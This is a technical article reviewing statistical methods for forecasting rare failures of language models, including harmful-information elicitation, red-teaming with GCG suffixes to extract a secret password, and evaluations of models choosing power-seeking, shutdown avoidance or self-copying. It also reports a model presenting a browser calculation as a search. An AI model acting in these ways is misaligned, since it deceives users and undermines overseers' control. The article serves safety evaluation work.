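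In February 2025, Erik Jones and colleagues at Anthropic proposed measuring how close each query comes to producing a failure, then extrapolating from the pattern among the closest ones. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares this to taking a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and predicting how cold the deeper water is. The comparison also suggests how the method could fail. In summer, many lakes have a layer some meters down where the temperature drops sharply, and readings taken above it would not reveal the drop.

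### From yes or no to a probability

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token and usually draws one at random according to these probabilities, so the same query can get different answers. The elicitation probability p(x) of a query x is the probability that an answer drawn this way shows a given behavior.

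A single refusal is weak evidence about p(x). Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model trained to refuse them. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most probable token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each.

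If the behavior is one particular output with tokens o₁, …, o_T, the elicitation probability is a product:

p(x) = P(o₁ | x) · P(o₂ | x, o₁) · … · P(o_T | x, o₁, …, o_{T−1}).

Because the tester already knows the output, the model can compute all these factors in a single pass. For example, if an output has 20 tokens and each has probability 0.5, then p(x) is about one in a million. Random sampling would need about a million answers to produce this output once, but the single pass gives its probability even if the failure never occurs in the test.

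The probability of a whole sentence tends to be very small, so Jones and colleagues often used only the probability of the keyword with the dangerous information. For multiple-choice questions, such as whether a model would resist being shut down, they used the probability of the letter for the undesirable answer.

Measuring the probability of one fixed output misses every other way of giving the same information, and Angell and colleagues criticize the method for relying on such hand-written proxies. The alternative is to draw many answers and count how many show the behavior. Jones and colleagues did this in a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, drawing 100 answers per query, and 500 where fewer than ten queries had produced the behavior. This takes far more compute than a single pass, and a query with an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 would still usually get an estimate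 of zero. Newer methods reduce the number of answers needed. Angell and colleagues report a reduction by a factor of 10 to 20, and Pernice and Aranguri report a factor of 30 in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*.

An elicitation probability applies only to the exact wording of a query. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to defeat the safety training. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original and 1.5 × 10⁻³ for the most harmful rewording. A test with one wording per topic may therefore be a poor guide to what users will get when they ask in their own words.

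### Three measures of risk

Suppose that users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁, …, pₙ. Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities.

The worst-query risk is the largest of these probabilities, max(p₁, …, pₙ). It matters because users can resubmit a query. If the worst query has a probability of 0.065, someone who sends it 50 times has a 97% chance of getting the behavior at least once.

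The behavior frequency is the fraction of all queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold τ:

f(τ) = P(p(x) > τ).

With τ = 0.5, it gives the proportion of queries that produce the behavior more often than not.

The aggregate risk is the probability that at least one of the n answers shows the behavior when each query gets one answer:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

If n queries are drawn independently from one distribution with mean elicitation probability p̄, the probability that at least one of them elicits the failure averages 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ. When n is large, this can be close to 1 even if each query is unlikely to elicit the failure.

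The worst-query risk, the behavior frequency at the threshold τ, and the mean p̄ all depend on the quantile qₙ, the elicitation probability that one query in n reaches or exceeds. Jones and colleagues use qₙ itself as the forecast of the worst-query risk. The behavior frequency is 1/n for the n at which qₙ = τ, and p̄ is the average over the whole distribution.

Angell and colleagues also give the probability that the worst of n queries exceeds τ as 1 − (1 − f(τ))ⁿ. Estimating f(τ) by the fraction observed in the test gives zero for every τ above the highest observed probability.

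### A straight line through the ten highest scores

Probabilities are awkward to extrapolate because a straight line soon passes 1. Jones and colleagues therefore convert each one into an elicitation score,

ψ = −log(−log p),

where log is the natural logarithm. A probability of 10⁻⁶ has a score of −2.63, 0.01 has −1.53, 0.5 has 0.37 and 0.99 has 4.60. The score increases with p and has no upper limit, so any value that a line reaches corresponds to a probability below 1.

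Let S(ψ) be the survival function of the scores. The Gumbel-tail method assumes that for high scores its logarithm is a straight line:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a < 0.

The tester scores all m queries in the evaluation set, keeps the ten highest scores, and estimates S at each one. Schwarzer and Niekum infer from a published plot that Jones and colleagues used i/(m + 1) as the estimate for the i-th highest score. The tester then fits a and b by ordinary least squares, minimizing the squared errors in log S over the ten points.

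To forecast the score that one query in n exceeds, set S = 1/n, so that aψ + b = −log n. Solving for ψ gives

ψₙ = −(log n + b)/a.

The original paper prints this formula with the wrong sign on b, which Schwarzer and Niekum correct. Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log qₙ = C · n^(−1/|a|), where C = e^(b/a).

This is a power law for −log qₙ, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies it by the same factor. The probability qₙ itself does not grow by a constant factor.

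### A worked forecast

Suppose a tester scores 1,000 queries. The ten highest scores have estimated survival values from about one in 100 to one in 1,000. If the elicitation probability is 10⁻⁶ at the one-in-100 level and 10⁻⁴ at the one-in-1,000 level, with the other points on the line between them, then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third for each tenfold increase in n. The fitted values are a = −5.68 and b = −19.5, so the power law is −log qₙ = 31.1 · n^(−0.176).

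The last column of the table gives the aggregate risk from the top 1% of queries alone, assuming the line holds for all of them.

| Queries (n) | −log qₙ | Probability that one query in n exceeds (qₙ) | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 0.8 | 0.45 | almost 100% |

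If the tester had drawn one answer to each of the 1,000 queries, they would almost certainly have seen no failures. Yet a million queries are forecast to probably produce at least one, even though the riskiest query among them would typically have only a 0.065 probability of producing a failure. About half of the total risk comes from the riskiest 1 in 22,000 queries, and a test of 1,000 would probably include none of those. Based on the same line, only about 1 query in 2.4 billion would produce the behavior more than half the time.

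The sign error matters here. With the wrong sign on b, the forecast for a million queries would be 0.997 instead of 0.065.

Even if the line is exactly right, qₙ is only a typical value for the worst query. In nine cases out of ten, the highest elicitation probability among a million queries would lie between 0.04 and 0.20. The line also has to be estimated from ten points that cover only one factor of ten in rarity, and a forecast for a million queries extends it over three more factors of ten. If the probability at the one-in-1,000 level were 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 10⁻⁴, that forecast would be 0.012, less than a fifth as high.

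### Why assume a Gumbel tail?

If the tail index is zero, the peaks-over-threshold approximation gives the excesses y over a high threshold the survival function e^(−y/σ), so log S is close to a straight line with slope a = −1/σ. The scores need not have a Gumbel distribution, as long as the distribution of their maxima converges to a Gumbel distribution.

Jones and colleagues support the assumption with the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem. But the theorem also permits two other extreme value laws, and convergence to the Gumbel law doesn't guarantee that log S is straight over several factors of ten. For the normal distribution, log S curves downward. A line through its one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 levels puts the one-in-a-million level at 5.4 standard deviations, which only about one draw in 27 million exceeds. The true level is 4.8. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore treat a straight log S as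 a separate assumption.

The specific reason to expect a Gumbel tail is an analogy with scaling laws. A language model's average loss on new text falls roughly as a power law in the computation used to train it. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the text. Taking the best of n queries is also a kind of optimization, so perhaps −log p for the best query falls as a power of n.

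Jones and colleagues offer this analogy as intuition, not proof, and the two processes are quite different. Training changes the model in steps that build on each other, whereas here the model is fixed and each query is an independent draw. The training loss is also an average over many texts, while the worst-query risk depends on one extreme query. Many scaling laws also include a constant below which the loss never falls. If the analogy extended to that constant, −log p would level off above zero, and p would have a ceiling below 1.

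A related power law does have a proof. Suppose a model makes k independent attempts at each of many problems. On a problem with success probability p, the chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially with k. Across a whole benchmark, though, researchers had found that the negative logarithm of the average success rate falls as a power law, k^(−b). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proves that under mild conditions this happens if and only if the density of the success probabilities is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero, so the power law comes from the very hard problems. The result also explains why one version of Llama 3 did not follow the power law. Attackers could get it to misbehave on every prompt within the permitted number of attempts, and its success probabilities had no such tail near zero.

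For the Gumbel-tail method, the corresponding condition for the line to continue forever is that the fraction of queries with an elicitation probability above 1 − ε is about (ε/C)^|a| for small ε. In the worked example, one query in 7 × 10¹⁹ would have a probability above 0.99, which is too rare for anyone to check by observation. The forecast for a million queries needs the line to stay straight only as far as a probability of 0.065, but neither the theorem nor the analogy shows that it does. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's tests on dangerous information, where most forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

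### A forecast that always ends at 1

The fitted slope a is always negative, because higher scores are by definition rarer. As n grows, −log qₙ therefore shrinks toward zero and the forecast probability tends to 1 for every model and every behavior, so the method cannot detect a ceiling that protects a model.

Suppose the model's operator adds a filter that blocks 99% of harmful answers at random, whatever the query. Then no elicitation probability can exceed 0.01, so −log p cannot fall below 4.6. Suppose also that the excess of −log p over 4.6 halves with each tenfold increase in n. If this excess starts at 9.2 for one query in 100, the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000 probabilities are again 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, as in the worked example. But the true level is now 0.0056 instead of 0.065 for a million queries, and 0.009 instead of 0.45 for a billion.

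A tester could hardly detect the difference from the ten observed scores. Halfway between the two ends, at about one query in 316, the elicitation probability is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ without the ceiling and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ with it, a difference much smaller than the random variation in the ten highest scores. A tester who knows about the filter can fit the line to the unfiltered probabilities and divide the forecast by 100, but one who has only the scores has no reason to do so.

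If log S is linear in the score ψ, log p has a reverse Weibull tail. The tail's right endpoint is exactly zero, the largest value log p can take, and its index is −1/|a|, or −0.18 in the example. The CLEVER score uses the same family of distributions but estimates the endpoint from the data. The Gumbel-tail method fixes the endpoint at p = 1 in advance and estimates only how quickly the tail approaches it. This avoids having to estimate the endpoint from data, and such estimates are very unstable. If p has a ceiling below 1, the forecast will eventually be too high, which is safer than being too low.

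The forecast may also be so far below the limit of 1 that the limit doesn't matter. If the one-in-1,000 query had a probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁻⁴, the forecast for a billion queries would be only 0.00007.

Whether elicitation probabilities have a ceiling can depend on which queries are included. Almost any model will produce a given sentence if the query asks it to repeat that sentence. Jones and colleagues removed queries that contained the dangerous keyword to simulate an attacker who doesn't already know the answer. Including those queries would make probabilities near 1 easy to reach, but these wouldn't show whether the model reveals information the user lacks.

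### The same kind of queries, only more of them

The forecast extrapolates only to a larger number of queries. It assumes that the evaluation and deployment queries are independent draws from the same distribution. This was true by design in the misuse experiments, because a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each dangerous question from the same instructions, and Jones and colleagues randomly split them into evaluation and deployment sets.

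Real users' queries are not a random sample from such a generator. Jones and colleagues suggest drawing test queries from past use or from a small trial release, but they did not study what happens when the query distribution changes. When an attacker finds a query that works, others can copy it. Deployment queries are then no longer independent, and a one-in-a-million query may arrive thousands of times a day.

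Even when a test samples from the right distribution, a small one can miss a rare kind of query, and the fitted line then describes only the other kinds. Developers can reduce the risk of both a mismatched distribution and missed queries if they keep measuring elicitation probabilities after release and refit the line as queries accumulate, which Jones and colleagues propose as a form of monitoring. Once a million real queries have been scored, forecasting the next ten million extends the line by only a factor of ten, and the fit includes any new kind of query that users have started to send.

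## How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on several of Anthropic's models. In each experiment they generated a large set of queries, fitted the line to a small part of it, and compared the forecast with measurements on the rest. They report most errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low, and an error of 2 means it was off by a factor of a hundred.

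### Requests for dangerous information

The largest experiment covered 19 topics, ten on dangerous chemicals and nine on biological agents, with 100,000 generated queries for each. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base version of each (the network before it is trained to be an assistant). For the worst-query risk, evaluation sets had 100 to 1,000 queries and deployment sets had 10,000 to 90,000.

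For comparison, Jones and colleagues made forecasts with a log-normal baseline. It takes the mean and standard deviation of all the elicitation scores in the evaluation set, assumes the scores are normally distributed, and calculates the expected maximum of n such scores. The table gives the average errors in orders of magnitude.

| Quantity | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
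| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The Gumbel-tail method did better on all three measures, but an average error of 1.7 still corresponds to a factor of about 50. The reported absolute errors in worst-query risk were all below 0.02, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the probability of producing one exact sentence is usually tiny. A forecast of one in a billion when the truth is one in a thousand is off by a factor of a million, yet its absolute error is only about 0.001.

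Across these settings, 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within one order of magnitude of the true value. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.4 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 2,500. The average error therefore greatly overstates how far off a typical forecast was.

The direction of an error also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes a model look safer than it is. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, and the baseline did so in 72%. The baseline's underestimates also tended to be larger. An unbiased method would be too low about half the time, so the Gumbel-tail method tends to overestimate the risk. Jones and colleagues do not report how many of the very large errors were underestimates.

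The paper's introduction and Anthropic's public summary both report that 86% of forecasts were within one order of magnitude. That figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, while the 72% covers all combinations of sizes. The next table shows the average error in worst-query risk for some of these combinations.

| Method and evaluation set | 10,000 deployment queries | 50,000 | 90,000 |
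|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-tail, 100 queries | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| Gumbel-tail, 1,000 queries | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |
| Log-normal, 100 queries | 2.10 | 2.25 | 2.77 |
| Log-normal, 1,000 queries | 2.03 | 2.26 | 2.51 |

The results tables have no entry for 900 evaluation queries. The closest entry, with 1,000 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, has one of the smallest errors in the tables, so the 86% comes from a setting where the method did unusually well. With only 100 evaluation queries, the method was no better than the baseline at forecasting 10,000 or 50,000 queries.

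The paper's statement that both methods get worse as the deployment set grows describes only the baseline well. With 100 evaluation queries, the Gumbel-tail error falls from 1.87 at 80,000 deployment queries to 1.33 at 90,000, even though the forecasts for 90,000 extend the line furthest. A drop that large is probably noise, because two sets of these sizes drawn from the same 100,000 queries share at least 70,000.

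### How often a query succeeds, and whether any does

To forecast the behavior frequency, Jones and colleagues set thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9. They drew 1,000 random evaluation sets for each topic and made a forecast only when the set was expected to contain fewer than one query above the threshold. They used the keyword probabilities, which assume that the earlier words of the target answer are already in place. These probabilities measure the risk from an attacker who can write the beginning of the model's answer, which an ordinary chat user usually can't do.

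The average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about six. It fell only slightly as the evaluation set grew, from 0.84 with 100 queries to 0.76 with 1,000, while the baseline's error rose from 3.3 to 4.0. The baseline uses a normal curve, which thins out too quickly at the top, so even a modest underestimate of the highest scores makes it vastly underestimate how many queries pass a threshold.

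Averaging the logarithms of the forecasts from all the random evaluation sets halved the Gumbel-tail error to 0.38, so about half of the original error came from which queries each set happened to contain. A tester with one evaluation set cannot remove that half, because the averaged forecast uses far more queries than any single set contains.

To test forecasts of the aggregate risk of at least one failure, they simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, the average error grew slowly from 1.14 for 10,000 deployment queries to 1.36 for 500,000. But the larger deployments repeat queries from the same 100,000, so they include none more extreme than the worst of those.

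The log-normal method is a weak baseline in all these tests. It is fitted to the whole distribution, most of which provides little information about the extremes, and it assumes that the normal curve is still accurate far out in the tail. A more informative comparison would fit another tail shape to the same high scores, such as a generalized Pareto distribution with an adjustable tail index. Jones and colleagues did not make this comparison, but they suggest testing the fit of the different extreme value distributions in future work.

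### Forecasts from sampled answers

The smaller experiment, which sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, came closer to what a developer wants to know. It covered 10,000 queries, and Jones and colleagues kept only topics on which no query had succeeded more than half the time in a preliminary test.

Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. Using the highest probability in the evaluation set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude, a factor of three. The average absolute error of the forecasts is 0.172 in the main text but 0.12 in the appendix, compared with 0.29 for the highest observed probability.

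These errors are much smaller than the 1.7 in the main experiment, partly because the probabilities are much larger. If the true probability is 0.5, a forecast can be too high by at most a factor of two. The extrapolation was also shorter, since the deployment sets had 1,000 to 10,000 queries and the smallest were no larger than the largest evaluation sets.

The most important forecasts warn of failures that the evaluation missed. The method predicted a value above 0.5 in 75% of the cases where at least one deployment query had an elicitation probability above 0.5 but no evaluation query did. A method that always predicted a value above 0.5 would score 100% on this measure, and the paper doesn't report how often the method predicted such a value when no deployment query exceeded 0.5. These false alarms are a concern because the Gumbel-tail method overestimated more often than it underestimated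 in the main experiment.

In the same cases, the average absolute error was 0.16 for the forecast and 0.57 for the highest observed probability. Part of this difference comes from how the cases were selected, since a method that predicts no change will do badly on cases chosen because the probability rose.

The log-normal baseline did not work here because too many queries produced no harmful answer among those sampled. The Gumbel-tail method uses only the ten highest scores, so it works even when many scores are zero. Its average error for the behavior frequency was 0.76, about the same as in the main experiment. The sampled data support the claim that the method works for more than the probabilities of fixed sentences, though on a much smaller scale.

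### Misaligned choices

In the third experiment, which involved no attacker, Jones and colleagues wanted to forecast whether any of a large number of system prompts would lead the model to make an undesirable choice. System prompts are standing instructions that developers often give a model to adapt it to a job such as sales or medical advice.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 100,000 system prompts that varied by field, tone and level of detail. The same model was then asked 107 questions, each with two possible answers, one of them undesirable. The undesirable answer was to seek power in 41 questions, to avoid being shut down in 33, and to copy itself or important information elsewhere in 33. The table gives the average errors in forecasting the highest probability of the undesirable answer under any of the system prompts.

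| | Gumbel-tail, absolute error | Log-normal, absolute error | Gumbel-tail, orders of magnitude | Log-normal, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single questions, all cases | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Single questions, nothing above 0.5 in evaluation | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| Groups of ten questions | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Anthropic quotes the absolute errors in the first row, which make the Gumbel-tail method look more than twice as accurate as the baseline. That row includes questions on which some system prompt in the evaluation set already made the undesirable answer the more likely one, so a developer would know about them without a forecast. The second row excludes those questions, and its errors are closer together, at 0.14 for the Gumbel-tail method and 0.18 for the baseline.

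For the third row, Jones and colleagues combined the model's answers to ten random questions of the same type, using the mean, the geometric mean or the minimum of the ten probabilities. The baseline had the smaller absolute error, but the Gumbel-tail method had the smaller error in orders of magnitude. The size of the evaluation set explains most of the baseline's advantage. With 1,000 system prompts, the absolute errors were almost equal. With 100, the Gumbel-tail method did clearly worse, because its line through the ten highest scores depends heavily on chance, while the baseline uses all 100 scores.

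The Gumbel-tail method still gave false reassurance less often, underestimating the highest value for the groups of questions 21% of the time, compared with 80% for the baseline. When forecasting the fraction of system prompts that make the undesirable answer to a question more likely than not, its average error was 1.0 orders of magnitude, compared with 4.1 for the baseline. Making the evaluation set ten times larger did not reduce this error.

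Jones and colleagues warn that a model's answers to artificial multiple-choice questions may not reflect what it does when it can respond freely. Even a perfect forecast of these answers would therefore not show how often the model would seek power in practice.

### Choosing between two query generators

A rough forecast can still be useful for making a decision. In red-teaming, testers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, often using another model to write them. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who must choose between two such generators, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, where Sonnet costs 10 to 100 times as much per query. The tester tries 100 to 1,000 queries from each, forecasts the highest elicitation probability that each could reach within the budget, and spends the whole budget on the one with the higher forecast.

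The forecasts picked the better generator in 63% of cases, compared with 54% for always choosing the generator that was better more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time, but the paper does not report the corresponding figure for always choosing the same generator. It reports 223 settings, but the sizes, budgets and prices it lists allow only 123 under its own rules, so 223 is probably a misprint. The settings also reuse the same queries, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent settings would.

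According to the paper, the forecasts tended to be too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. This could favor the cheap generator. If the budget covers 50,000 queries from the cheap generator and the other generator costs ten times as much per query, the tester extrapolates to 50,000 queries for the cheap one but only 5,000 for the other, so the cheap generator's forecast is likely to be inflated more.

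### What 100,000 queries can test

Most of the uncertainty about these results comes from the size of the query collections. With 100,000 queries per topic, there are nine separate pairs of evaluation and deployment sets when the deployment set has 10,000 queries. There is only one pair when it has 50,000 or more, so each combination of topic and model provides a single forecast. If the 86% covers all 19 topics and four models, it is based on 76 forecasts. These forecasts are not independent, because all four models received the same queries, but even if they were, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 92%.

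The longest worst-query forecasts extend the line from 100 queries to 90,000, a factor of 900. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their deployment sets were small enough to serve as evaluation sets, and explain that checking forecasts on millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. They expect the method to work at that scale too, since it "only requires slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 queries to a billion covers six factors of ten, while going from 1,000 to 100,000 covers two, and the experiments don't show that the line stays straight over the other four.

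The misuse queries on each topic were also unusually similar, because one model wrote them all from the same instructions. Forecasting for a larger number of queries is easiest when the queries are this similar.

Each forecast was a single number with no margin of error. A developer told that the worst-query risk is one in 10,000 would want to know whether one in ten is also plausible. Jones and colleagues propose adding uncertainty estimates, among other improvements.

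### Use by laboratories and tests on newer models

All the Claude models in these experiments date from 2024. Anthropic presents the method as a way for developers to act on rare risks before releasing a model, but its summary gives no example of Anthropic doing so. A web search found no use of the method in system cards, the safety reports that labs publish with new models, from 2025 and 2026. This is weak evidence, since a lab could have described such a forecast in other words.

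OpenAI uses a different approach, counting failures instead of extrapolating to them. As described in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write a replacement. The share of replacements that show a given fault is the forecast rate for the new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues evaluate this approach in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), using about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehavior.

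Williams and colleagues compared these forecasts, unlike the Gumbel-tail forecasts, with how often the faults occurred when real people used the models. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a fault in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later measured 35.2. They attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the live system. Overall, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that each fault would stay as common as in the previous model, but they were usually better when a fault's rate changed by at least half.

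The approach works only for failures that happen often enough to be counted. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and correcting for the resulting bias. They cite Jones's paper as relevant to this problem but do not use its method.

No replication of the original misuse experiment on newer models appears to have been published. Schwarzer and Niekum chose not to attempt one because it would have required releasing material that could help someone cause harm. Angell and colleagues predicted the worst-query risk on unseen queries for more recent models, but without fitting a tail. They randomly divided 7,725 rewordings of 309 harmful requests into 30% for evaluation and 70% for deployment. The deployment set was therefore only 2.3 times as large as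 the evaluation set, and almost every request had rewordings in both. Their predictions were accurate, which shows that the observed distribution carries over to similar queries, but the experiment did not test extrapolation to much rarer ones.

In another experiment, Schwarzer and Niekum applied the Gumbel-tail method to real user prompts and eleven open models, and it underestimated the highest risk for every model. This is the closest thing to an independent test of the method on newer models.

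## What makes the forecasts go wrong, and can it be repaired?

In the experiments at Anthropic, the Gumbel-tail method overestimated the worst-query risk more often than it underestimated it. On real user prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum found the opposite error in every model they tried. Their paper, released in May 2026 and later revised, explains how one method can produce both. For a large evaluation set, approximately,

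forecast − highest deployment score = rank term + curvature term − missing-kind gap.

The rank term exists because the line depends on a few scores whose true rarity is unknown. The curvature term appears when the tail does not follow a straight line. The missing-kind gap appears when the deployment set contains a rare and dangerous kind of query that the evaluation set lacks.

We can measure these errors in units of σ, which is how much the elicitation score rises when queries become e (about 2.7) times as rare. In the earlier worked forecast from 1,000 queries, the line had a slope of −5.68, so σ was 1/5.68, or 0.176. An error of 1σ has the same effect as misjudging the number of deployment queries by a factor of 2.7.

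### Ten scores give only a rough slope

Even if the tail is perfectly straight, the ten highest scores fall at random places along it, so the fitted slope varies from one evaluation set to the next. The most precise unbiased estimate of σ is the average amount by which the top nine scores exceed the tenth. These excesses behave like nine independent exponential draws, so the estimate has a standard error of σ/√9, or about a third of σ. The least-squares estimate is somewhat less precise.

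This matters more the further the line extends. For a deployment set 100 times as large as the evaluation set, the forecast lies about 6.1 units of log-rarity beyond the middle of the ten points, so an error of a third in σ moves it by about 2σ. In the worked example, the forecast probability for 100,000 queries was 0.017. One standard error either way gives a range of 0.003 to 0.06, and two give 0.0002 to 0.14.

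Schwarzer and Niekum calculate that, with 44 evaluation queries and 891 deployment queries, the forecast has a root-mean-square error of 3.2σ on a perfectly straight tail. Part of this error comes from random variation in the deployment set, which no forecast can remove. They also show that no formula that shifts and rescales along with the ten scores could bring the error below 2.3σ.

Fitting the line to more scores reduces the noise, but the extra scores are less extreme and may not lie on the same line. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations with ChatGPT. When they scored conversations by how improbable each token of the reply was under a small model, fitting the line to 500 scores instead of 10 raised the average error from 1.1σ to 6.7σ.

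### Why the usual line rises too fast

The rank term is also biased upward. The method treats the i-th highest of m scores as the level that a fraction i/(m + 1) of all queries exceed (the Weibull plotting position). This is the correct average for the fraction, but the line uses the fraction's logarithm, and the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. On the log scale, the highest of 1,000 scores typically belongs at about one in 1,780, but the method puts it at one in 1,001. The tenth highest belongs at one in 105, and the method puts it at one in 100. The ten points are therefore too close together in rarity, and the line through them rises too fast.

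The direction of the regression adds to the bias. The method predicts log-survival from the score, which gives a faster rise than predicting the score from log-survival, unless the ten points lie exactly on a line. With a squared correlation of 0.9, for example, the line rises 11% faster.

The table gives the resulting bias for ten scores from a straight tail and a large evaluation set. The last column expresses this bias as an equivalent error in deployment size.

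| Deployment set relative to evaluation set | Average forecast error | Deployment size overstated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | +0.28σ | 1.3 |
| 10 times | +0.79σ | 2.2 |
| 100 times | +1.53σ | 4.6 |
| 1,000 times | +2.26σ | 9.6 |

In the worked example, the average forecast for 100,000 queries corresponds to a probability of 0.059, but the worst query typically has a probability of about 0.025. The bias may also explain why the overestimates that Jones and colleagues saw in their red-teaming experiment grew with the length of the forecast.

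A different plotting position removes most of the bias. In 1963, Gringorten proposed giving the i-th highest of m scores a probability of (i − 0.44)/(m + 0.12), which is one in 1,786 for the highest of 1,000 scores. The remaining bias ranged from −0.42σ to +0.20σ over 49 combinations of settings. Schwarzer and Niekum also derive corrections that remove the bias exactly when the tail is straight.

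Schwarzer and Niekum argue that a bias toward overestimating risk is not a reliable safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the deployment size and the tail. A cautious developer who might prefer to keep the bias would do better to make the forecast accurate and then add a deliberate margin.

### Tails that bend

The line's forecast is too high if scores rise more and more slowly as queries become rarer, as they do for a normal distribution, and too low if they rise faster and faster, as they do for a lognormal or Pareto distribution. As the evaluation set grows, this error becomes small relative to the noise for normal and lognormal tails, but not for Pareto tails or tails with a regular upper limit.

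A tail can also bend beyond the range of the evaluation set. Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 WildChat conversations to forecast the extremes of several measurements among 50,000. A straight tail would have given an average error of +0.8σ, but the error was +1.9σ for reply length and +2.5σ for an automatic toxicity rating. They suspect that both tails flatten near an upper limit that the evaluation set did not reach. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the errors changed irregularly with the size of the evaluation set.

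### A kind of query that the test missed

Suppose that 0.32% of queries belong to a dangerous kind and the rest are fairly harmless. An evaluation set of 44 queries has a 0.87 probability (0.9968⁴⁴) of containing no dangerous ones, and a deployment set of 891 has a 0.94 probability (1 − 0.9968⁸⁹¹) of containing at least one. Both happen about 82% of the time. The ten highest evaluation scores then come only from the harmless kind, so the forecast is the same whether the dangerous queries have an elicitation probability of 0.01 or 0.99.

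These numbers come from a password game that Schwarzer and Niekum designed to create this problem. A system prompt gives the model a secret password and tells the model not to reveal it, and each query tries to extract the password. Most queries use standard tricks. The dangerous 0.32% end in a string of tokens found by GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), an attack program that searches for text that makes the model more likely to output the password. In a later version of the game, the forecast for one password was typically off by about five orders of magnitude, and it was ten orders of magnitude too low in an unusually bad split of that password's queries.

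Making the test larger improves the forecast only slowly. A test needs about 935 queries to have a 95% chance of including one dangerous query, and including just one can make the forecast less stable, because a single very high score tilts the line. The line describes dangerous queries reliably only when all ten top scores come from them, which here would take well over 3,000 queries.

Fitting a different curve doesn't solve this problem. A generalized Pareto distribution can follow a bend in the observed scores, but like a straight line, it is fitted without the missing queries. Calibration adjusts new forecasts according to the errors of past ones, so it can correct for the average error, but it can't identify which new evaluation sets are missing such queries.

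### Eleven models and real prompts

For their test on natural data, Schwarzer and Niekum used 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in the WildChat dataset. The risk score was based on the probability that a model's reply begins with a word on a list of offensive terms. They tested six Qwen3 models and five Gemma 3 models, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. For each model and deployment size, they repeated the forecast 200 times with fresh random prompts.

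The table gives the median factor by which the true highest probability exceeded the forecast from 44 prompts, at the deployment size where the method did worst.

| Qwen3 model (parameters) | Too low by a factor of | Gemma 3 model (parameters) | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8 | 270 million | 55 |
| 1.7 billion | 46 | 1 billion | 5 |
| 4 billion | 26 | 4 billion | 34 |
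| 8 billion | 26 | 12 billion | 160 |
| 14 billion | 28 | 27 billion | 246 |
| 32 billion | 19 | | |

Neither family shows a steady trend with size. Choosing the worst deployment size for each model makes the errors look larger than they would at a typical size, and the paper claims only that the forecasts were too low at some sizes. An evaluation set of 44 is also so small that its ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of it. The line therefore describes ordinary toxic prompts as much as extreme ones.

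The error can change direction as the evaluation and deployment sets grow. For the smallest Qwen3 model and a similar collection of prompts, the average error was −2.5σ with 1,000 evaluation prompts, +0.35σ with 5,000 and +3.4σ with 25,000. The deployment set was always ten times as large as the evaluation set. The eleven-model result therefore doesn't justify a standard upward correction, though it does show that the method can give false reassurance on real prompts.

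### Training the model to be forecastable

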